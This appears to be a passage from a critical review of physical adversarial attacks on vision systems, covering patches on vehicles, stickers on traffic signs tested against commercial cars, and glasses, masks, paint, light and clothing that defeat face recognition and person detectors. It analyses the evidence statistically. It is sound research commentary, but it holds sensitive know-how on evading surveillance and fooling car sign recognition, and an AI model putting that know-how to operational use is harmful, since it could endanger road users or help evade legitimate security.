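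Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on the detection threshold researchers choose. If a patch lowers a detector's confidence in a car from 0.9 to 0.6, the attack fails at a threshold of 0.5 but succeeds at 0.7. In the successful attacks on one detector that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, the vehicle's remaining scores were between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5, so the same attacks would have failed at a threshold of 0.4. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold before the test or, as Du and colleagues did, by plotting the detection rate at every threshold.

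The choice of measure can matter just as much. Woo and Lee's main finding is that patches on the ground around a car work best digitally, while patches on the roof work best physically. This holds when the measure is confidence, which fell by 86% with the ground patches and 73% with the roof patch in the digital test. But mean average precision fell further with the roof patch even in the digital test, to 6.0% compared with 7.5% for the ground patches, so by that measure the reversal disappears.

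### What 4 successes in 30 trials can show

Suppose a printed patch hides a person in 4 of 30 independent trials, or 13.3%. The exact method for a 95% confidence interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, asks which true success rates would make this result surprising. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which four or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{30}{k}p^k(1-p)^{30-k} = 0.025$$

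This gives *p* ≈ 0.307. The lower limit, about 0.038, is the rate at which four or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 3.8% to 30.7%, so the data fit a patch that works anywhere from once in 26 attempts to nearly once in three.

Now suppose that a plain sticker of the same size hides the person in 2 of 30 trials. The adversarial patch has twice as many successes, but that is weak evidence that its pattern matters. If the pattern made no difference, the patch would still get at least four of the six successes by chance about a third of the time.

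When an attack never succeeds, the calculation is simpler. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Shrestha and colleagues used this formula for their physical test. They printed small decals, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without its decal. A model photographed at a proportionally shorter distance looks as large as a real vehicle seen from a drone. In the 21 pairs of photos that matched the simulated range of altitudes, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. With *n* = 21, the upper bound is 0.133.

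The corresponding rate in the simulation was 0.121. This is below the bound, so the physical trials don't rule out that the printed decal works as well on the models as it did in the simulation. If it does, 21 independent trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time. Zero successes in the physical trials is also compatible with a decal that never works once printed. Shrestha and colleagues say they have not established a gap between simulation and reality.

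Three more failures would have brought the bound down to 0.117, just under the simulated rate. That would still have been weak evidence, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If pairs from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven trials than to 21, and the bound for seven is 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues also excluded photos they had taken from closer than the simulated range, and there was one success among them. They estimate that a proper test would need around 100 pairs.

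### Why the recent results differ

| Study | Physical target | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Real cars, filmed from above | Bare cars | Roof patches cut confidence by 25–80% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Model vehicles, photographed from above | The same models without decals | 0 of 21 vehicles hidden |
| Yuan and Zhang | Seven objects, from under 1 m to over 3 m | Two simulations | Chosen wrong label in 45.3% of photos |
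| Bagley and colleagues | Cardboard figures, 2–9 m away | Black screen and random noise | Lower confidence, but erratic across distances |
| Zhu and colleagues | Vehicles and people | The same scenes without patches | Pictures only |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Du and colleagues measured a fall in confidence, while Shrestha and colleagues counted vehicles the detector missed. A patch that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.6 counts as a 37% reduction in the first study, but as a failure in the second if the detector still reports the vehicle.

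The attacks also differed in strength before printing. Shrestha and colleagues restricted their decal to colours they had measured from their own printer, removed detail too fine for a drone's camera, and kept the decal close to an ordinary cargo design. In a separate simulation against a segmentation model, similar restrictions lowered the success rate of a smaller decal from 4.2% to 0.1%. Yuan and Zhang gave their attacker an easier task, with full knowledge of the classifier, a patch covering about a fifth of the object, and a camera fairly close by. Printing may therefore explain little of the difference between their 45% success rate and the decal's 0% on the model vehicles.

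### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The best-known attack on road signs is the stop-sign sticker attack from the 2017 dispute, which Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues published in 2018. They varied the distance and angle, a much more demanding test than photographing a print on a desk, but the target was only a classifier, and no commercial car was involved. The method is known as RP2, and a later version hides signs from detectors.

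*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, in which printed signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions. This showed that such attacks were possible, but not how common the weakness is, because the result covers only one system.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four recent car models from leading brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both. The researchers tried three published attacks, including RP2, that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors. They didn't have access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on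 the cars. They drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack and detector.

The cars recognised unaltered signs every time. The attack failed on all three drives in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded on all three drives in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

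Performance on research models also poorly predicted which attacks would work on a car. RP2 had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that succeeded. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car tested, although its inventors had reported a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

Three drives per combination is very few. By the formula above, three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The pattern across all 30 combinations is much more convincing than any single entry. But the attacks were compared with unaltered signs, so the results don't show whether a plain sticker would also have defeated the vulnerable car.

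Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This looks too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four brands.

They also found that three of the four cars store a sign and its position until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object after about three seconds. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where the sign had been. The three cars still responded as if it were there.

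Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, one second is enough for the car to store it, and an attack has a 50% chance of working in each second. To hide a real sign, the attack must work in all five seconds, and to plant a false sign it needs only one:

$$P_{hide} = 0.5^5 \approx 3\%, \qquad P_{fake} = 1-0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

Averaged over individual frames, both attacks would have a success rate of 50%.

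Wang and colleagues applied a more general version of this calculation to the published attacks, using outdoor measurements with research models. RP2 hid the sign from the detector it was designed for in nearly every frame at 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average was 56.8%, but after allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues put its chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at 6.6%.

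The calculation treats each stretch of road as independent, which probably exaggerates the effect. Neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works in one second is more likely to work in the next. If it worked in either all five seconds or none, hiding and faking would both succeed 50% of the time.

Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph as a precaution, which may have made the cars look safer than they would be on the road. At that speed, a car has about 13 seconds to detect a sign over the last 30 metres, compared with a little over two at 30 mph. An attack with an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second would succeed about 5% of the time over 13 seconds but 64% of the time over two.

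Memory can't explain all of the failures, either. The car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the car that two attacks defeated does remember signs. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably explain much of the rest, but Wang and colleagues couldn't check because the manufacturers keep their software secret.

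## Glasses, stickers, make-up and light that defeat face recognition

The first well-known physical attack on face recognition was tested indoors with three people. Researchers have since tried hats, masks, face paint, 3D-printed surfaces and invisible light. Depending on the attack, the attacker controls the colours of a small flat surface, the colours of the skin, the shape of the face or the light that reaches the camera.

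### Three people in printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues tested their 2016 glasses on themselves. Three of the researchers posed for 30 to 50 photos with each pair, at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression and only slight head movements. The team had trained the two networks it attacked, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the three wearers, so it knew everything about both. Both networks recognised all three in every photo taken without the glasses.

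| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network gave the target a probability above 85% (ten-person network) or 90% (the other network).

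Frames of the usual size, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, never stopped the ten-person network from recognizing wearer C. C was the only person in its training data who wore glasses, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with C. The results for C against that network come from larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

The dodging experiments had no control in which people wore plain printed frames, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the face. Sharif and colleagues saw a hint of this when they drew glasses onto photos and sent them to Face++, a commercial service they had trained on the same ten people. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition in several photos. All four impersonations they tried on Face++ succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, but they never printed those glasses.

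A control with plain frames matters less for impersonation, because plain frames would rarely make the network output one particular name. But C's 16.1% against the ten-person network is not far above the 11% expected from a random choice among the other nine names. B's 16.2% against the 143-person network is well above chance.

Three years later, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, replaced the search for a single pattern with a neural network that generates many. The network draws eyeglass frames, and a second network learns to tell them apart from real glasses. Feedback from the second network and the face recogniser pushes the first network towards frames that look real and still produce the wrong name. The attack again assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the face recogniser.

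The new frames achieved about 70% impersonation on average, compared with 31% for the 2016 method. In its original test, shown in the table above, the 2016 method averaged 68% across six pairs of wearer and target, more than twice its rate in the later comparison. This difference shows that a test on six pairs can establish little about how well a method works.

Newer systems seem to be even harder to attack. Wei and colleagues say that flat accessories in general are less effective against commercial systems and easier for anti-spoofing checks to detect.

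### Hats, stickers and masks

A larger pattern gives the attacker more pixels to change. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with face stickers in which increasing the coverage from 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixels raised the success rate from 10% to 90%. It also cites an attack with a sticker on a hat, which worked better when the sticker covered 10% of the image than when it covered 6%. A hat has room for a large sticker that doesn't hide the face, and many people already wear hats.

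A face mask covers even more, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it attracted no attention. For *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would work for any wearer. Their software flattens each face into a map of its surface, places the mask on the map and converts the result back into a picture, so that the pattern curves as it would on a real mask. They adjusted the pattern to lower the similarity between each masked face and that person's stored embedding, averaged over many people.

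Researchers printed an adversarial pattern on paper and fabric masks and recruited 15 men and 15 women to wear them. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the recogniser's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 5.7% with the paper mask and 4.6% with the fabric mask.

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, report that their results contradict this, because masks over the nose and mouth failed to fool the recognisers they tried. But their masks came from product designers and had no optimised pattern. The two results are compatible if a mask fools a recogniser mainly through its pattern rather than by covering the face, and Petrelli and colleagues suspect that the computed pattern matters more than the object that carries it.

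### A forehead patch built from similarity scores

Sharif and colleagues designed their printed glasses with gradients, which an attacker can compute only with a copy of the network. They carried out their digital attack on Face++ without gradients, using only the names and confidence scores that the service returned. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a printed forehead patch without gradients, using only the similarity scores that a recogniser returns.

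The search starts with a blank grey rectangle. At each step, the software generates a batch of random soft-edged blobs, adds each one to the patch in turn and uses the recogniser to score how similar the patched face is to an unpatched photo of the same person. It keeps the blob that lowers the score most and repeats. From time to time it starts again from a blank patch, in case the early blobs are preventing further improvement. The search uses 10,000 to 20,000 scores, and the finished patch is meant to work on anyone.

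Kaznacheev and colleagues call this a strict black-box attack, but they queried ArcFace, which is public, so an attacker could run a copy and request any number of scores. The better test of a black-box attack is whether the patch also works on networks not used in the search. They tested two, FaceNet and SphereFace, by pasting the patch onto photos from LFW, a standard collection of celebrity faces. They also tested two controls.

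| What covered the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The figures are the share of photos that the network no longer matched to the right person. Against ArcFace, almost all of the effect comes from the optimised pattern. Against FaceNet, a picture of somebody else's forehead works 68% of the time, so the patch's high success rate is due in large part to FaceNet's weakness and only partly to successful transfer.

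In the physical test, ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera in 60-second videos, indoors and outdoors in daylight, while moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. The software compared each frame with the LFW faces and ten reference photos of each participant. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% of the indoor frames and 66% of the outdoor ones, and FaceNet in 92% and 96%. With a second collection of celebrity faces, all the rates were a few percentage points higher. The paper's limitations section describes the test as indoor only, which doesn't fit the outdoor results.

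Kaznacheev and colleagues report no physical results for the two controls, so the FaceNet figures are hard to interpret. The ArcFace result is more convincing because the controls had hardly any effect on ArcFace in the digital tests. However, ArcFace still identified the wearer correctly in about a third of the frames. A surveillance system that checked one frame per second would therefore identify the wearer about 20 times a minute.

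### A pattern on a phone screen

A printed patch can't change after printing, and its colours never quite match the intended ones. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, instead show the pattern on a smartphone that the attacker holds near the mouth.

They designed a separate set of patterns for each person, using three public networks at once. A pattern that lowers the match score on all three is more likely to exploit a weakness that other networks share. They then tested the patterns on a commercial face recognition camera whose software they couldn't inspect. Five volunteers each tried five patterns from each method five times, for a total of 125 trials per method.

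The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of trials with one version of the attack and 48% with the other, though it still detected a face with both. Patterns from three earlier attacks, including the adversarial mask, succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because they weren't designed for a phone.

The two versions differ in whether the search penalises abrupt colour changes. Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a screen makes this penalty unnecessary and that dropping it improves transfer. But on the camera, the version with the penalty succeeded 70 times and the version without it 60 times. With only five people, neither version is clearly better.

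They also say that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern left the person recognisable, which suggests that covering the mouth with a phone is not enough to prevent recognition. They give no counts for these controls.

An attack that succeeds 56% of the time is of limited use to someone who has to evade several cameras in a row. Similarly, a sticker that hides a road sign half the time rarely hides it for a car's whole approach.

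### Make-up and face paint

Make-up can cover the whole face and follows its shape exactly, but it usually fails without an optimised pattern. Petrelli and colleagues asked six product designers to imagine ways of avoiding recognition, without explaining what the technology could do. The designers produced 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 of them on themselves in front of live cameras, and 19 worked with every combination of camera and software. Most of the make-up ideas were not among the 19, possibly because make-up tends to emphasise facial features.

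They next built seven disguises and asked 14 people to wear them down a corridor, through a hall and up to a control gate. The recognition software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so they ran a larger test, with 39 people, only at the gate. Poor baseline performance is a common problem in realistic tests. If a camera often misses bare faces, some of the failures attributed to a disguise would have happened without it. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 British police test in London, in good light, in which live face recognition identified 89% of the people it should have. The other 11% were presumably not trying to avoid recognition.

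*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) sought a pattern that anyone could paint on by hand, so it considered only stripes and chevrons. Colours, band width and angle fully define each pattern, and the search adjusts these values instead of individual pixels. This makes the attack weaker than one that can choose every pixel freely, but small painting errors rarely matter. In simulations, slight changes to a pattern usually altered the recognisers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

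The researchers painted the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photos, covering five poses, two distances and four conditions: no paint, a random pattern and two optimised patterns. Ten recognition networks compared the photos. The researchers had set each network's threshold that day using the same people's unpainted faces, a choice that favours the recogniser.

| Pattern | Mean accuracy | Most affected network | Least affected network |
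|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Best optimised pattern | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |

The optimised pattern lowered mean accuracy by 19 points. The random pattern lowered it by almost 5, so about a quarter of the drop comes from having any paint on the face. The rest comes from the optimisation, but most networks still recognised most people wearing the optimised pattern.

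The patterns worked much better in simulation than on real faces. Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the patterns realistically to celebrity photos. The best pattern cut mean accuracy to 26%, compared with 80% on real faces. Part of this gap comes from the photos, since the celebrity pictures were taken in many settings, while the new ones were sharp and evenly lit, which makes recognition easier. A street camera might give results between the two.

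Some participants also wore their everyday glasses, and the networks recognised them better with the glasses on, by 1.9 points on average. Ordinary glasses therefore do not seem to hinder most current networks, although the two FaceNet models were exceptions.

Several painted participants said they couldn't unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that Face ID's threshold is strict enough for a moderate fall in similarity to lock out the owner. This is plausible, but they didn't count the failures or report whether the random pattern had the same effect. A member of Petrelli's team couldn't unlock a phone while wearing dusty safety goggles, which had no adversarial pattern.

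Face paint of this kind only helps with dodging. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe an earlier impersonation method that uses lipstick. It requires photos of both the attacker and the target, and a new search for every pair.

### Printed faces in three dimensions

Unlike paper or paint, a 3D printer lets the attacker alter the face's shape as well as its colour. The best-known example, AT3D (2023), produces a printed surface that the attacker wears over part of the face.

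A detailed 3D surface has thousands of points, and moving each one separately would give the search too much freedom. AT3D instead uses a *3D morphable model*, a statistical description of how human faces vary. A short list of coefficients determines the whole shape and colouring, so changing one might widen the nose and alter the cheeks at the same time. Every surface the search produces therefore looks fairly like a face.

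According to Wei and colleagues, this restriction helps the attack transfer to unknown systems. An arbitrary pattern may exploit an oddity of one network, whereas a surface with another person's features is more likely to affect any face recognition network, since all of them have to respond to such features.

Wei and colleagues report that, in physical tests, AT3D evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile phone systems and two access control systems. That is a wider range of commercial targets than for any of the flat patterns above. But the attack is much less convenient, because it requires specialised printing and a close fit to the wearer's face. Wei and colleagues add that the result also depends on print resolution and how the material reflects light, and that there are no agreed tolerances for either.

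### Light

A camera sensor responds to some infrared and ultraviolet light that people can't see. An attacker can use that light to change the picture without visibly changing the face.

The attack in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* uses glasses containing a small infrared laser that shines into the camera. The light spreads inside the lens and leaves a bright, blurred area in the picture. Weak light changes the embedding slightly and may produce a match with somebody else, stronger light hides the wearer's identity, and very strong light prevents the software from finding a face.

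Wang and colleagues tried 190 levels of laser power on five people, and on average only 18 levels (9.4%) hid the wearer from FaceNet. The same level could hide one person, make another look like a stranger and leave a third without a detectable face. They therefore simulate the laser's effect on photos first and use the result to choose a small range of levels for each wearer. With this preparation, they report success rates of up to 80% within about eight seconds. The preparation requires knowledge of the recognition network, the camera and the database of enrolled faces, but they also tested the attack with less knowledge, including on commercial models.

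Older light attacks work less well against current face detectors. Wang and colleagues ran two current detectors on the published pictures of a pair of glasses with infrared lights, meant to prevent face detection, and both detectors found the faces.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Angle Assault*, put ultraviolet emitters on a hat. The emitters sit around a curved surface, so some of them face the camera from almost any direction, whereas an attacker with a single laser has to aim it at the lens. The attacker has to choose settings such as the emitters' position and power without a gradient from the target system, so Yuan and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The program tries configurations in simulation, receives a reward based on how well each one hides the person, and gradually favours the kinds that earned high rewards.

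They simulate how the lights look by interpolating between frames of real video, so they don't have to work out from theory how a sensor responds to ultraviolet light. They report a substantially higher success rate than earlier attacks against black-box recognisers, and that the attack works from several angles.

Petrelli and colleagues provide some independent support. In their laboratory, glasses with ultraviolet lights fooled the recognisers under different lighting conditions, while infrared ones failed in daylight with one of the cameras. But they tried the ultraviolet glasses only on themselves, because the wires and battery were too awkward for other participants. They used visible light for the larger tests, knowing this might weaken the disguise.

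Projectors use visible light and can display far more detailed patterns. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) project a computed texture onto the attacker's face, so the attacker can impersonate different people with the same equipment. Their search for a texture models how skin scatters light and adds its own colour, and how the camera then processes the picture. Simply projecting another person's face doesn't seem to be enough, since Petrelli and colleagues tried it and the recognisers weren't fooled.

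An attacker can also change the lighting at the entrance instead of altering the face. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a search for coloured lighting that disrupts recognition. The search found similar colours for many faces, so the researchers tested three of them as universal attacks, with 100 photos for each combination of colour and angle. The most effective combination succeeded in 87% of cases. Such a lamp would affect everyone using the entrance, so it is closer to sabotage than to a disguise, and staff would probably soon notice that the system had stopped working.

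### Why the choice of target matters

The geometry of embeddings should make dodging easier than impersonation, and the laser experiments show how large the difference can be. Wang and colleagues picked five targets at random and had 15 people try to impersonate each of them at all 190 power levels, or 2,850 attempts per target. The attempts succeeded 0, 22, 17, 6 and 0 times, so even the easiest target had a success rate of only 0.77%.

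Wang and colleagues explain that some pairs of faces are too far apart in the embedding space for the laser to make one pass as the other. Success with the printed glasses also depended on the target, as wearer B impersonated one target in 88% of photos and another in 16%. An average impersonation rate is therefore a poor predictor of success for any particular pair.

An attacker who is happy to be mistaken for anyone in the database has a far easier task. In a test with 1,000 enrolled people, all 15 attackers matched at least one of them. This isn't surprising. If an attempt has a 0.3% chance of matching each enrolled person, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is

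$$1-(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 95\%$$

A door that opens for any of 1,000 employees is much easier to get through than a phone that opens for one owner, if both use the same threshold. An attacker with accomplices can improve the odds further by sending whoever most resembles someone in the database.

Many access systems, though, keep taking pictures until they recognise someone, so an impersonator wearing a laser can try different power levels. Sharif and colleagues point out that their 16% impersonation rates might be enough to open a door that allows unlimited attempts, but not one that locks after a few.

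### Why attacks fail on unknown systems

Most attackers have to design the pattern on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target, and the results vary widely. The phone-screen patterns lowered the similarity between a person's clean and patched photos to about 0.16 on MobileFaceNet, a public network, but it stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 on Face++. Leonenkova and colleagues don't say whether Face++ still matched the photos, and scores from different systems aren't directly comparable. But the earlier attacks they tested also scored about 0.8 on Face++, so their improvements made little difference there.

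Networks learn to rely on different details of the face because their developers use different designs and training photos. It is hard to predict which networks a pattern will fool. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested three sizes of the same network, all trained on the same photos. With the best face paint, the smallest was 97% accurate, the middle one 80% and the largest 95%.

Access to the target network doesn't always help either. Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised that pattern on a network called TransFace, which remained 91% accurate on the painted faces, while the accuracy of a FaceNet model not used in the optimisation fell to 49%. In this case, the target's general robustness mattered more than the attacker's access to it. The forehead patch also worked better on FaceNet than on ArcFace, the network used to design it. Transfer to FaceNet is therefore weak evidence that an attack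 would transfer to a good commercial system.

Attackers have two main ways to improve their chances. They can require a pattern to fool several stand-in networks at once, as with the phone screen, or search only among simple or face-like patterns, as with the face paint and AT3D. Both approaches exclude many patterns that would work on only one network.

The attacker also rarely knows the threshold. The face paint moved the typical similarity score towards the threshold on all ten networks, but often not past it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect their paint to work better when a system searches a very large database, because a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger who outscores the right person.

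Commercial services could also limit how much an attacker learns by trial and error. Kaznacheev and colleagues note that the free version of Microsoft's face service allows 20 requests per minute, so 10,000 scores would take more than eight hours. That delay wouldn't stop a patient attacker. The impersonations on Face++ in 2016 needed fewer than 150 queries on average, so a rate limit would hardly have slowed them.

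### When somebody is watching

Wang and colleagues assume that face recognition systems usually run without human observers. This is reasonable for an unattended door, where an attacker can hold up a phone or wear a patch on the forehead. At a staffed airport gate, a guard would probably question anyone who did this, even if the pattern defeated the software.

Sharif and colleagues tested how inconspicuous their frames were in a user study for the 2019 paper. Participants could tell the 2016 designs from real glasses, despite the smooth colours meant to make them look ordinary. This was a major reason for training the generator on real frames. Few other researchers have run such tests. Wei and colleagues note that even for attacks designed to be inconspicuous, researchers mostly argue that people won't notice them and don't measure how people react.

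Invisible light hides the attack from a guard standing next to the wearer, but a guard watching the camera feed may see a bright spot or a blurred face.

Face paint is conspicuous everywhere, but that matters less at a demonstration. Borsukiewicz and colleagues imagine people using it there to avoid automated surveillance, though they acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and more effective.

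What a guard can catch also depends on when the guard steps in. According to Petrelli and colleagues, British police require an officer to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This check can catch an impersonation, because the officer sees two different faces side by side, but it can't catch dodging, because the officer never reviews a person the software fails to match.

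## Clothing that hides a person from a detector

Glasses, face paint and forehead patches change the face or something close to it. A patterned shirt doesn't change the face and is meant to stop the software from detecting a person in the picture at all. Press reports often conflate the two. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, for example, opens by promising invisibility to face recognition software, then quotes a warning that tests on one object detector can't prove this.

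### Four separate tasks

| Task | What the software produces | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | A box around each person, with a confidence score | The whole picture |
| Face detection | A box around each face | Usually the whole picture |
| Face recognition | A similarity score or a name | The cropped, aligned face |
| Tracking | A link between sightings of the same person | Position, clothing, build or face |

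If a camera runs all four and a shirt makes the person detector miss its wearer, the face detector still searches the same picture separately, finds the face and passes on the crop. The shirt lies outside the crop, so it doesn't change the embedding, and the system can still name the wearer.

However, some systems look for faces only inside the boxes the person detector draws, so if the detector misses the person, the system also misses the face. A pattern close to the face, such as one on a scarf, might also confuse the face detector. Wilmore (2026), in *No Recognition*, describes tests by the security researcher Bill Swearingen in which the software sometimes found the person but not the face.

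Glasses can defeat face recognition without hiding the wearer from a person detector. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter tried on glasses designed to interfere with infrared face mapping. Her iPhone no longer recognised her, but a home security camera still sent its "human detected" alert. The camera sent no alert when she walked past wearing any of several patterned garments.

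A conspicuous shirt may even make its wearer easier to track. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) reports that American police have searched Flock's camera network for people by description at least hundreds of times, including for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". If an adversarial shirt hides its wearer from nine cameras but fails on the tenth, a search for the unusual shirt may find the tenth camera's picture.

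### How a pattern lowers the detector's confidence

A detector such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once", a family of open-source models) scores thousands of overlapping candidate boxes. Several usually fit a person fairly well, and the software keeps the best and discards the rest. Many detectors also give each box an *objectness* score, an estimate of whether it contains any object. The University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* is a sweater with patterns that came from a search that lowered these scores across several detectors.

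One surviving box is enough for the system to report a person. If three boxes score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.64 and the threshold is 0.5, a pattern that cuts the first two to 0.10 achieves nothing. A common approach is therefore to minimise the highest score, averaged over viewing conditions:

$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\Big[\max_i\ s_i(v(p))\Big]$$

Here *p* is the pattern, *v* a viewing condition and $s_i$ the score of box *i*. The search does not require a theory of why a pattern works, but Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist who makes such a shirt, offers one in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*. He thinks that saturated colours strongly activate the network's early layers and that overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. This is a plausible interpretation of the result, but he did not measure these effects.

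### Why cloth is harder than card

Early attacks on person detectors used a printed card, which stays flat. A shirt wrinkles, stretches and turns with the body, and an arm or a bag may cover part of it. Xu et al., in *Adversarial T-Shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World*, were the first to include these deformations in the search. Their shirt succeeded 74% of the time digitally and 57% physically against YOLOv2, compared with 18% for the best earlier physical attack. (The 63% in Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

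They modelled the cloth with a *thin plate spline*, a smooth warp that moves a set of control points $c_k$ on the flat pattern to their positions on the wrinkled shirt. A point *u* on the pattern moves to

$$g(u) = a + Au + \sum_k w_k\,\|u-c_k\|^2\log\|u-c_k\|$$

The first two terms shift, stretch and tilt the whole pattern, and the sum bends it. This works well for shallow wrinkles but less well for deep folds.

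Newer methods simulate the body and the garment in three dimensions. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, argue that patterns optimised frame by frame fail over a long video. They instead optimised patterns for shirts, trousers and hats to lower the detector's confidence across whole simulated walks, and report that printed garments reliably evaded detection indoors and outdoors.

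A researcher at Two Six Technologies describes two disguises, one of duct tape and one of cardboard squares, that failed because the simulation didn't capture how materials wrap, bend and cast shadows on a body. The cardboard also didn't stay facing the camera.

Repeating a small pattern all over a garment lets a camera see some complete copies from any side, even when it sees only part of the garment. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds its camouflage from small tiles and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. That figure is probably from simulation, since the paper presents its real garments as a further step.

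*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest physical success rate, 96.06%, against an undefended Faster R-CNN, an older detector. Even clothes this effective may not defeat a tracker. Suppose a tracker checks ten frames a second and drops a person after three seconds without a detection. If the clothes hide the wearer in 96% of frames, independently, the chance that they do so for all 30 frames of a given three-second period is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. As with the road signs, neighbouring frames aren't independent, so the real chance is higher.

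Some cameras also record heat, which an ordinary print does not hide. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. Five volunteers wore the clothes in groups of two to four, and the researchers compared them with ordinary clothes and clothes with a random pattern.

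### Simon Weckert's shirt

Weckert designed his "digital camouflage" in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin subway stop. Koebler (2026) watched a demonstration and reported on it for the news site 404 Media in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. A camera running YOLO drew a box labelled "PERSON" around Weckert. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

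The repetition makes it unlikely that the detector missed him by chance. But Koebler held up the shirt instead of wearing it, so his test was closer to the old tests with printed cards than to a test of clothing on a moving body. He also didn't try a plain shirt as a control.

There is some evidence that the shirt works when worn. A reporter for Gizmodo used a similar detector that runs in a web browser, and it drew boxes around people far in the background but not around the man in the shirt. So the detector was working, although those people were at a different distance and had nothing in front of them. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) also documents the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, but with his own YOLO system rather than the police system. Several pictures on his page are labeled "AI-generated" in German and can't count as evidence.

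No outsider has tested the shirt on the police system, whose manufacturer is secret. Weckert acknowledges this and adds that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. Dezeen less carefully reports that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt.

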